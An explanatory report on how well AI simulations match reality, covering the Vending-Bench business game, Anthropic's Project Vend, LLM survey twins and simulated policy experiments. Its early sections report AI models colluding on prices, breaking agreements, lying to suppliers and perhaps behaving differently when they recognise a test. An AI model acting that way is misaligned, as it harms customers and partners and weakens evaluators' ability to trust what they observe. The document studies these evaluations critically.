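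In late July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the rankings with an average of $11,182. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 5's average was about 18% of that estimate.

However, Andon Labs calculated the $63,000, and no person earned it by playing. The calculation used the most profitable product that models had found in the game, a family-size bag of Doritos, and assumed, among other things, that a good player could get suppliers to halve their prices. The estimate is useful for showing that models have room to improve in the game, but it doesn't measure what a skilled person would earn from a real vending machine, because it relies on the game's own sales equations.

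### Price agreements in the Arena

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which models with neighbouring machines can email, trade with and pay one another. On 24 July 2026 it tested Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones, because each used a human pseudonym.

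All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. In the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and made it the cheapest seller on the street.

Sol finished first with a balance of about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives a figure of $11,182 for Opus 5 in its account of the competition, but that was the model's average when it ran a business alone.

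Collusion had also appeared in earlier versions of the test. In June 2026, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a post from Andon Labs, described five Arena runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In its written reasoning, Fable 5 called one of its plans "technically collusion" and went ahead with it anyway.

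### What a final balance leaves out

Competitors who agree on a minimum price break the law in the United States and most other rich countries, even if one of them cheats on the agreement the same day. The game has no competition authority, so the extra profit counts in full. A fuller measure of what a strategy is worth to a company would be

$$V = \pi - qF + \sum_{t>T}\beta^{\,t-T}\pi_t$$

where $\pi$ is profit up to the end of the game at time $T$, $q$ is the chance of getting caught, $F$ is the cost of the penalty, $\pi_t$ is profit in later periods and $\beta$ gives those periods less weight. Vending-Bench measures only $\pi$. If a price agreement adds $1,000 to profit but carries a 5% chance of a $30,000 fine, it loses the company $500 on average, and the game would still count it as a gain of $1,000.

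Even this formula counts only the company's interests. A price agreement also makes customers pay more for drinks, and a government scoring business advice would want to include that cost.

The last term covers reputation. Rivals in the Arena can retaliate against a broken promise during the year, so the score includes some of the damage, but none that would come after the year ends. A player that knows when the game ends has little reason to keep its word in the final weeks, while a real shop will need its suppliers and neighbours next year.

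The evidence is mixed on whether bad behaviour raises the score. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Anthropic models deceived others to get ahead. It found no such deception by Opus 4.8, though the model still joined price cartels. A company that chose its AI manager by final balance alone would have preferred one of the more dishonest models.

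Honest models can also win. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the Fable 5 post supports part of his claim, because it describes GPT-5.5 turning down every offer to fix prices. The models also differ in general ability, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of honesty. A better experiment would run the same model twice, once with an instruction to obey competition law and once without, and compare the balances.

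### Whether the models know it is a game

People often bluff and break promises in games when they would not at work. An AI model that recognises a simulation might do the same, and so look worse than it is. It might also behave better than usual because it suspects that someone is testing it.

Little published evidence shows which of these happens in Vending-Bench. Claude World, a second-hand account of a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers and organised a price cartel, suggests that the model probably acted differently because it understood that the setting was artificial, and reports that Andon Labs was not especially worried about the behaviour for that reason. This is weak evidence of why the model behaved as it did, because a model can write that it is in a simulation without changing its decisions, or recognise one without writing anything.

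Researchers could test whether a model fixes prices because it recognizes the simulation. They would run the same business twice, with obvious signs of a simulation in one version and as few as possible in the other. If the model fixes prices equally often in both, recognition probably isn't the cause. They could also give the model a real shop to run.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* presents its physical shop as the next step after Vending-Bench, a way to see how the simulated research carries over to the real world. During the first phase, in spring 2025, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

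The shop lost money. Claudius sold some goods for less than they cost, including metal cubes that staff had asked for as a joke, and at one point told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Anthropic's employees often chatted with it for fun, and some talked it into giving them discounts. The simulated customers could not have exposed that weakness in the same way, because an equation decides what they buy and they don't chat with the manager.

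For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and appointed another AI, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. The finances improved and weeks with losses became rare. But the chief executive was often as generous to customers as Claudius was, and an employee once briefly took over the job by manipulating an election. Because the models, tools and management all changed between phases, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better models, the part that Vending-Bench measures.

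Andon Labs has also put vending machines in other offices. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines at AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. The AI agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and Andon Labs charges them a fee for help with jobs such as restocking. The sales figure can't be compared with a Vending-Bench balance, because it leaves out costs and combines sales from machines run by six different models.

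The physical shops are also an unusual test because most customers work in or around the AI industry, and many enjoy trying to trick the manager. A model that fails there might do well in a shop with more typical customers, such as one in a hospital lobby.

To test whether Vending-Bench ranks models correctly, Andon Labs would need to rotate several models through all of the same real vending machines and compare each model's profits with its simulated balance. Without the rotation, a worse manager could easily look better because its machine was in a busy office.

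## How closely language-model respondents match real people's answers

Simulated respondents are easier to check against reality than a business game or a tax simulator because researchers can ask people and the model the same questions.

### Building a simulated population

The simplest method, used in the Canadian study, is to put a short profile of the respondent in the prompt. Argyle and colleagues introduced it in 2023. They described thousands of respondents to a long-running US election survey and had a model predict how each had voted. The survey company Verasight reports in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* that the predictions matched 90% of the real votes. It also warns that tests on past elections can't separate skill from memory, because the model may have read about the results in training.

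In 2024 Park and colleagues built digital twins of over 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. People don't answer a survey identically when they take it twice, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. By this measure, the twins averaged 85% on a large US social survey. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

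A cheaper way to build a twin is to use the person's answers to earlier surveys instead of an interview. Researchers can also fine-tune a model (train it further) on real people's answers. Or, instead of simulating individuals, they can ask a model what share of the public would choose each answer, as Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) do.

If the population consists of individuals, it also needs the right mix of them. Analysts draw profiles from census or survey records and give each a weight, so the estimated share choosing answer $k$ is

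$$\hat p_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,a_{ik}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $a_{ik}$ is 1 if respondent $i$ chooses $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the number of real people whom respondent $i$ represents. Weighting corrects the mix of people but not what they answer. If the model misjudges young men, giving young men more weight can make the total worse.

### The Pew experiment

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published a test called *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really*. Pew built AI twins of members of its panel of randomly selected US adults. Each twin's profile included the person's age, race, income, religious attendance and past votes, plus 71 answers from a 2025 survey of political attitudes. GPT-5.1 added comments on each person, written as if by a social scientist. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered each survey as that person, one question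 at a time, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Pew used 6,700 people from its January 2026 survey, 3,398 from March and 4,981 from April.

Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. The average gap was more than 15 points on about 28% of questions. The margin of error for a simple random sample of 3,400 people is under 2 points. Each twin was a simulated copy of someone who had taken the same survey, so the errors came from the twins' answers, and adding more twins would not have helped.

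Pew chose its set-up using the January survey, so the January results were not a held-out test. The average error was 11.3 points in January, 14.7 in March and 11.2 in April, which suggests that the tuning didn't make the January error look much lower than it should.

| Group | Average error over the three surveys (points) |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 |
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 16.1 |
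| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 13.6 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |
| Hispanic adults | 13.9 |
| Asian adults | 13.5 |
| White adults | 12.5 |

The error for all adults is smaller than for any of the groups, partly because opposite errors cancel. In *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions*, Pew reports a question on whether the United States was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in its war with Iran. The twins put agreement 9 points too low among Democrats and 29 points too high among Republicans, but only 10 points too high overall. A simulator that seems accurate enough for the whole country may therefore be much less accurate for the group a policy targets.

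The twins also did not reproduce a change in opinion. Approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the simulated figure was 46% in both months. Nearly all of the error came from Republicans. In April, the simulation would have supported an adviser's claim that the government's policies were no less popular than in January.

### Answers that no twin chose

Real respondents chose every answer option in the three human surveys, but Pew found that 47% of questions in the simulation had at least one option that no twin chose. For example, 98% of twins answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real adults. The twins' answers on abortion also varied less than real adults' answers, but the difference was smaller.

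| Abortion should be | Real adults | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 23% | 13% |
| Legal in most cases | 37% | 49% |
| Illegal in most cases | 28% | 37% |
| Illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |

The twins nearly matched the overall balance of opinion, with 62% on the legal side compared with 60% of real adults, but none of them wanted a complete ban. Some of the errors look like stereotypes. In the simulation, 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 43% of real Hispanic adults.

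A model can produce this pattern even if it makes a sensible guess about each person. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain profile support a road toll and 40% oppose it. If the model gives every twin with that profile the most likely answer, it will be right for 60% of them, but simulated support will be 100%. Asking for percentages, as Gong and colleagues do, avoids this problem. Pew acknowledges that such estimates are generally more accurate for totals, but it used individual twins to see where the errors arose. Its 12-point error may therefore be larger than that of the best method for estimating national opinion.

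### Too much knowledge and too little doubt

The surveys included 13 factual questions, on subjects such as the US Constitution and NATO. According to Pew, people answered about half of them correctly and the twins about 80%. Only 52% of real adults correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 98% of twins. The twins scored higher even though the prompt stated that it was realistic for people not to know things. When a twin did not answer correctly, it nearly always chose "not sure" rather than a wrong answer.

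On opinion questions, people chose "not sure" 16% of the time and the twins 4%. Simulated respondents that are too rarely unsure or too well informed could distort a score for policy advice. Many benefits reach only people who know they exist and understand the rules, so a simulated public that knows too much would make a complicated benefit look better than it is.

Only 3% of the twins said they had heard a lot about data centres, though, compared with 25% of real adults. Another 3% said they had heard nothing at all, compared with 26% of real adults, and almost all the other twins had heard "a little".

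### How the choice of model changes the public

Pew repeated the January survey with GPT-5.1 and described the differences in *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model*. GPT-5.1 was slightly less accurate, with an average error of 13.3 points compared with 11.4 for Opus 4.6. More importantly, GPT-5.1 generally chose answers at the ends of a scale, while Opus 4.6 generally chose answers in the middle. Among real people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 65% approved of him very strongly, compared with 88% in GPT-5.1's answers and 46% in Opus 4.6's.

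In the real survey, 38% of Republicans thought members of Congress from their party had an obligation to support Trump's programme. In simulations using the same profiles, the figure was 19% with Opus 4.6 and 73% with GPT-5.1. If an adviser told Republican members of Congress that their voters would accept disagreement with Trump, the advice would look safe in the Opus 4.6 simulation and reckless in the GPT-5.1 simulation.

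Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, compared 45 models on 20 collections of human answers, ranging from opinion surveys to economic choices. If $P$ is the real split of answers, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ an equal split among the options, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the gaps between two sets of percentages. (In practice, they divide by the average distance in each collection.) If people split 70–30, a prediction of 80–20 scores 50, a prediction of 90–10 scores 0, and a unanimous one scores −50, although all three have the right majority.

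The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models did better, but longer reasoning before answering did not help. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, improved predictions where most people agree but worsened them where people are divided, partly because it narrows the range of answers. This is a problem for policy work, because governments mostly need advice on questions that divide people. Religious and ideological groups were the hardest to simulate.

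All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier. Their scores correlated strongly (0.94) with results on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so current models would probably do better. But Pew's results show that large errors remained in early 2026, at least when models answered as individuals.

*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (PNAS, May 2026) tested 15 models against seven real surveys on five types of statistical pattern. It found that models given only a few facts about each person tend to reduce a varied population to a handful of simple types. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with a 2024 US survey and found a similar problem in the links between opinions. In the simulated populations, one opinion predicted a person's other opinions much better than it does in reality, so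 people who want both lower taxes and tighter gun laws, for example, would be too rare.

### What 500 answers add to a twin

More detail about each person ought to help, and Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, tested how much. They used twins built from people's answers to over 500 questions, which had taken about two and a half hours to complete. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and registered 164 outcomes in advance. For each outcome,

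$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average gap between person and twin}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

They also measured the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins, which shows whether the twins can tell people apart.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
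| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 2 points better than a generic model and 12 points better than random answers. The full profile did not improve accuracy significantly over the 14 demographic facts, but it did improve the correlation. For example, if two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7, a demographic model might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control.

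A correlation of 0.20 is still weak. Park and colleagues reported a much higher one, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure even if its answers reflect only which statements most people agree with.

The twins' average answer to a question typically differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, which is a squared error of about $0.12\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The average of a random sample of $n$ people has a squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, and Peng and colleagues note that the twins were roughly as accurate as a survey of 10 people. A government that wants to know the average opinion on a single question would therefore usually do better to ask a few dozen randomly chosen people.

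They describe five distortions in the twins' answers:

- Insufficient individuation. Answers varied less among twins than among people in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the twins were closer to the generic model than to the people they copied.
- Stereotyping. Full twins were closer still to twins built from demographic facts alone, so the model seems to have made little use of the other answers.
- Representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
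- Ideological bias. Twins were more trusting than their originals, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- Hyper-rationality. Twins knew too much and avoided some common errors of judgement, although they did reproduce a well-known bias when the experiment was a classic one that the model had probably read about.

The ideological bias is the most direct problem for scoring advice because it favours particular options. A simulated public that is too willing to pay for healthcare will overrate a tax-funded health plan compared with a cheaper one. The reduced variety in answers would do less harm if the government only needed to know which option most people prefer.

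### Where the estimates are close

Some simulated answers were very accurate. Opus 4.6 put dissatisfaction with the state of the country at 70%, and the real figure was 69%. Its estimate that 63% of people felt their side had been losing in politics matched the real figure exactly. Pew's *Appendix B* (2026) lists 23 questions from January on which at least one of the two models had an average error of 5 points or less, including questions on serious subjects such as tariffs, asylum and police searches.

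But the two models mostly succeeded on different questions, and Pew found no topic on which either was reliably better. Someone who scores advice on a new question therefore can't tell beforehand whether a model will answer it accurately. Models may be more accurate on familiar political questions. *Synthetic Sampling Report II* mentions an error of about 4 points on Trump's approval rating in Verasight's first study, but Pew's twins missed the same figure by 9 to 12 points in 2026. Across a wider range of topics, Verasight (2026) reports an average error of 14.5 points, with smaller errors on politics and larger ones on personal experience. That average excludes questions that allow several answers, because the model did so badly on them.

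Fine-tuning is promising, but the evidence is mixed. According to the PNAS paper, preliminary results show that training on data from the relevant field makes simulated populations significantly more realistic. Peng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on their own participants' earlier answers, and Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour. Overall, neither did better than ordinary GPT-4.1, whose best correlation in any set-up was 0.23. Peng and colleagues suggest that Centaur may have been held back by the older model it was built on.

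*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. That seems right for work such as finding confusing questions before a survey, because people's real answers can later expose the simulation's mistakes.

### Fourteen Senate races

Elections are a good test because the result becomes known on a set date, after the model has made its prediction. For the US midterms of November 2026, Verasight simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. It drew them from a table of 21 million types of voter, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and recent figures on party support. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each simulated voter was to choose each candidate. Verasight finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election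 and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin (root-mean-square, points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it gains if simulated respondents do badly. It also used preliminary results, and with only 14 races, the difference between the two methods could partly be luck. Much of the error in both methods came from a lean in the same direction. Removing that lean would leave errors of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, because the squared error is the squared lean plus the squared spread around it.

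The simulation did worse than the polls, but not disastrously. Some of its accuracy must come from the 2024 results used to build the table of voters rather than from the language model. For most policy questions, there is no such record of how people in each state recently answered.

Verasight also compared its simulated voters with a large survey of real ones. The simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right but understated their size. It was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose votes are hard to predict from their party loyalties.

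### The people who would lose

A policy can help most people and badly hurt a few, and a simulation with too little variety tends to lose the few. Suppose a city plans to move its bus stops further apart. The change would save 85% of passengers 10 minutes a day, but the other 15%, who can't walk far, would lose an hour. The average passenger would lose half a minute:

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 60 = -0.5$$

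If only 3% of the simulated passengers have trouble walking, the average becomes a gain of about 8 minutes. An adviser who recommended the change would then score well for a plan that wastes people's time. Even if the real average were positive, the city might want to keep a few of the old stops, and the simulation would give it little reason to look into that.

The Columbia results make this more worrying, because twins were less accurate for people with low incomes and little education, who often depend most on public services. Pew's twins also missed the extremes of daily life. About 5% of real adults said they slept four hours or less a night, but no twin did. An analyst scoring new rules on night shifts could not fix this by weighting, because an answer that no twin gives has a share of zero whatever the weights. Statistical corrections that use a limited number of real answers can help,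 but only if the real sample includes enough of the people the simulation missed.

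## Whether simulated people respond to policies as real people do

A survey records what people think now, but a score for policy advice depends on how much a policy would change what they do. Suppose that 20% of eligible households apply for an insulation grant, and a simpler form would raise this to 24%. A simulator that predicts 21% with either form is off by at most 3 points, but it wrongly predicts that the new form has no effect. Many policies shift behaviour by only a few points, so errors as large as the 12-point average in Pew's simulated polls could easily hide a real effect or create a false one, unless the errors are nearly the same with and without the policy.

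Researchers can check for this by simulating experiments that have already been run on people.

### Seventy survey experiments

In July 2026 Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, others read a different one or none, and everyone answers the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 the profile of an imaginary participant, including age, education and party, along with the message and the questions, and asked how that person would answer. After simulating a sample for each group, they calculated the predicted effect as

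$$\hat\tau = \bar a_{\text{message}} - \bar a_{\text{comparison}}$$

where each $\bar a$ is the average simulated answer in a group.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of groups of people. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had a hypothesis. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), a working paper based on a slightly different set of effects, reports 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet published or online by the model's training cutoff, which is evidence against simple memorisation.

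GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects much less accurately. Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology notes in a commentary that its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters make the same mistake, according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*. Combined predictions from GPT-4 and human forecasters were more accurate than either alone.

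Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower than in the main archive, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The megastudy results are probably more relevant to scoring advice. In the main archive, a model can do well partly by recognising that one topic is easier to influence than another. Megastudies are harder because they compare several ways of influencing the same thing, such as vaccination, which is the choice a government usually has to make.

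Survey experiments also mostly measure stated opinions and intentions. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) looked at real behaviour, using 276 field experiments from leading economics journals. They described each experiment to a GPT model, rather than simulating its participants, and asked the model to choose between the true conclusion, the reverse and no relationship. The model chose correctly 78% of the time. Journals publish relatively few findings of no effect, so "no relationship" was probably seldom the right answer, and guessing between the other two options would have scored better than one in three.

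Chen and colleagues asked the model each question several times. The model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. It did worse on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. An analyst who repeated a question many times to check the answer would therefore miss most of the mistakes.

Effects that differ between groups or situations seem to be even harder to simulate. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the size of one effect depends on something else. A policy that helps tenants but not homeowners involves an interaction, and relying on a simulator that misses it could direct money to the wrong people.

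### When predicting no effect would also pass

A simulated effect can match a real one even if the simulator ignores the intervention. Many interventions barely work, so a simulator that always predicted no effect would often come close to the truth.

Shao and colleagues worked out how often this happens. They used a standard test in which a simulated effect counts as a match if

$$|E| + 1.645\,SE_E < \delta$$

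where $E$ is the simulated effect minus the human one, $SE_E$ is the standard error of that difference (its uncertainty from sampling), and $\delta$ is the largest error the researcher is willing to accept. For someone who always predicts zero, the error is simply the human effect $b$, so the prediction passes whenever

$$|b| + 1.645\,SE_b < \delta$$

This condition doesn't depend on the simulator, so it can be checked before running a simulation. Suppose an experiment found an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.06. The left side is then about 0.15, and a prediction of zero is certain to pass with a margin of 0.20.

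They applied both tests to GPT-4's 156 predictions from the *Nature* archive, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations.

| | Matches out of 156 |
|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 58 |
| Both | 42 |
| GPT-4 only | 16 |

GPT-4 matched fewer human effects than a prediction of zero did. However, it matched 16 effects that the zero prediction missed, while a simulator that ignored the treatments but had the same random noise as GPT-4 would be expected to match only 1.6. This is good evidence that GPT-4's answers respond to what the participants read. Its other 42 matches add very little to that evidence.

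The same comparison helps to interpret the correlation of 0.81. GPT-4's raw predictions had a squared error only 10% lower than always predicting zero. When Shao and colleagues rescaled each study's predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies, the reduction was 66%. The predictions therefore contained a lot of information about which effects were larger, but their raw values were nearly useless until corrected with human data.

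Shao and colleagues also tested a more recent model than GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments about social norms. In one, with 4,003 American participants, the treatment group learned that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message had small effects on people's intentions, such as the intention to discuss climate change. Sonnet matched three of the four effects on intentions that the team had chosen in advance, but predicting zero for each would have matched all four. The message was most directly about what other people think. On questions about that, it moved people's answers by 0.351 standard deviations and Sonnet's by 0.065.

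Shao and colleagues say that they chose to emphasise the belief result after seeing the data, so it needs replication. If it holds up, it is evidence against correcting simulated effects by halving them. GPT-4 overestimated effects in the archive by a factor of about two, while Sonnet underestimated this one by a factor of five. The right correction may depend on the model and the outcome.

### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

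In practice, the people who most want a simulation have no experiment to compare it with, so they usually check whether the simulated answers look like real ones and hope that the estimated effects are then accurate too. Li and Ji (2026) tested that assumption in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*.

Li and Ji used an experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant received one of 11 interventions or none. For example, some read about the scientific consensus, and others wrote a letter to a future generation. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, through a task that let participants get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji gave three language models each participant's profile and the text of any intervention they received, and asked the models to predict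 all three outcomes on a scale of 0 to 100.

For comparison, they fitted two ordinary regressions that predicted the outcomes from the same personal details.

| | Average error in a person's answer (points) | Average error in a treatment effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting effects were about twice as large. Comparing the methods only on how well they predicted answers would have made them look roughly interchangeable.

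The regressions had a big advantage, though, because Li and Ji trained a separate one for each intervention, using answers from people who had received it. A government considering a new policy has no such answers, so it could not use these regressions instead of a language model. The human benchmark is also noisy. The data covered 62 countries and 12 groups, with only about 80 people per group in the average country, so no method could have reduced the error in effects to zero.

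The results for different prompts are more worrying because they do not depend on the regressions. Li and Ji tried several prompts on people who had received no intervention and picked two for the full test. One of them showed the model six real answers from similar people in the same country and experimental group. All three models predicted individual answers most accurately with this prompt, but their error in estimating intervention effects rose in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

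The other prompt told the model to infer a person's environmental values and sense of obligation before predicting the answers. It improved individual answers in some cases and worsened them in others, but reduced the error in effects in 8 of 9 combinations, to an average of 5.4 to 5.8 points. A team that picked its prompt by realism, the only measure available without an experiment, would have chosen the first prompt and made its policy scores worse.

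Realism also does not show where a simulation can be trusted. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. Two other climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in total, also showed no consistent relationship.

The three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, are small and now old, and all three experiments were about climate change. Larger current models may well predict effects better. The twofold gap might change with a different model, but accurate answers still wouldn't guarantee accurate predictions of effects.

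### Actions that follow attitudes too closely

Most of the largest errors were in the tree-planting task. In the human data, people who believed more strongly in climate change planted only slightly more trees, with a correlation of 0.11. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated people, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values.

If simulated people act on their opinions much more reliably than real people do, the simulator will overrate advice to run a pro-cycling campaign compared with advice to build a cycle lane.

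Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to argue against protecting the environment. Simulated attitudes generally shifted in the expected direction, but the simulated effects on action showed no consistent pattern. The model seems to have been poor at predicting how a particular text would affect what people do.

But the tight link between attitudes and actions can't be the whole explanation for the errors, because the prompt about values produced both the tightest link and the most accurate effects. When Li and Ji told the model to treat attitudes and actions as independent, its errors on action grew for all three interventions they tried. An analyst also can't fix the problem just by mentioning it in the prompt. A prompt saying that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes reduced the error for one intervention, barely changed it for another and added 8 points for the third.

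### What else changes when the price changes

A simulated experiment can go wrong even if the model represents human behavior well. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (George Gui and Olivier Toubia, 2023) describes one reason. Changing one detail of a prompt can also change the model's assumptions about what the prompt leaves out. Economists call this confounding, because the effect of the detail is mixed with the effects of those other changes.

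In an invented example, a shop is considering raising the price of a soft drink from \$2 to \$5. At \$2, 60% of its customers would buy one, and at \$5 only 20% would. An analyst asks simulated customers about each price in separate prompts that don't mention where they are. At \$2, the model assumes an ordinary shop. At \$5, it assumes a stadium on a hot day, or perhaps a larger and better drink, because that is where people usually see that price. In the stadium, 50% of customers would buy the drink.

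Let $f(p,u)$ be the share who buy at price $p$ in circumstances $u$, and let $u_p$ be the circumstances the model assumes at that price. The simulated effect is then

$$f(5,u_5) - f(2,u_2) = [f(5,u_2) - f(2,u_2)] + [f(5,u_5) - f(5,u_2)]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the price, a fall of 40 points. The second is the effect of moving the customers to a stadium, a gain of 30 points. The simulation therefore shows a fall of only 10 points. For every 100 customers, the shop would really take \$120 at the lower price and \$100 at the higher one, but the simulator predicts \$250 at the higher price. An adviser who recommended the increase would score very well, even though it would lose the shop money.

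A real experiment avoids this by assigning prices at random to customers in the same shop. Policy prompts have the same weakness as the drink prompts. If a prompt describes a £30 daily charge for driving into a city, the model might assume worse traffic or better trains than it would if the charge were £5. The two charges would then be scored for cities that differ in more than the charge.

The obvious remedy is to describe the circumstances in detail and keep the description the same for every option. Shao and colleagues built each simulated person from a real participant's answers before the intervention, then used that same person with and without it. This keeps the respondent the same, but the model might still fill in other circumstances differently, and no prompt can list them all. The analyst could also state that the price was picked at random, although real customers would not usually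 know that.

### Policy simulations and the evidence behind them

Few simulations of actual policies have faced a test as demanding as these experiments. For *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) simulated how people in the United Arab Emirates reacted to COVID-19 restrictions, a response that epidemic models have to assume. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ten invented residents and a number from 0 to 100 for how strict the rules were. The model estimated how likely each resident was to go to work, use public transport and so on. The researchers then used data from April 2020 to March 2021 to convert these estimates into changes in people's movements as recorded by Google.

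The simulation was tested on dates from October 2021 onwards. Its average error over six types of place was 25.8 points, compared with 32.5 for a standard statistical method. But the simulation had the larger error in three of the six, and its lower average came from workplaces, where its error was 7.6 points and the statistical method's was 70.5. Without workplaces, the simulation's average error would be about 29 points and the statistical method's about 25.

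This is a held-out test of levels, but it doesn't show what would have happened under different rules. To examine that, Koaik and colleagues varied the strictness of the rules on one day in April 2020 and looked at how many simulated residents stayed at home.

| Strictness | Share staying at home |
|---|---|
| 60 | 73% |
| 90 (actual) | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

Koaik and colleagues checked that the share rose with strictness and levelled off near the top. A simulator would pass this check whether looser rules cut the share by 5 points or by 40, and a government deciding whether to reopen would need to know which figure was right. Koaik and colleagues accept that their counterfactuals show plausible behaviour and don't identify causal effects.

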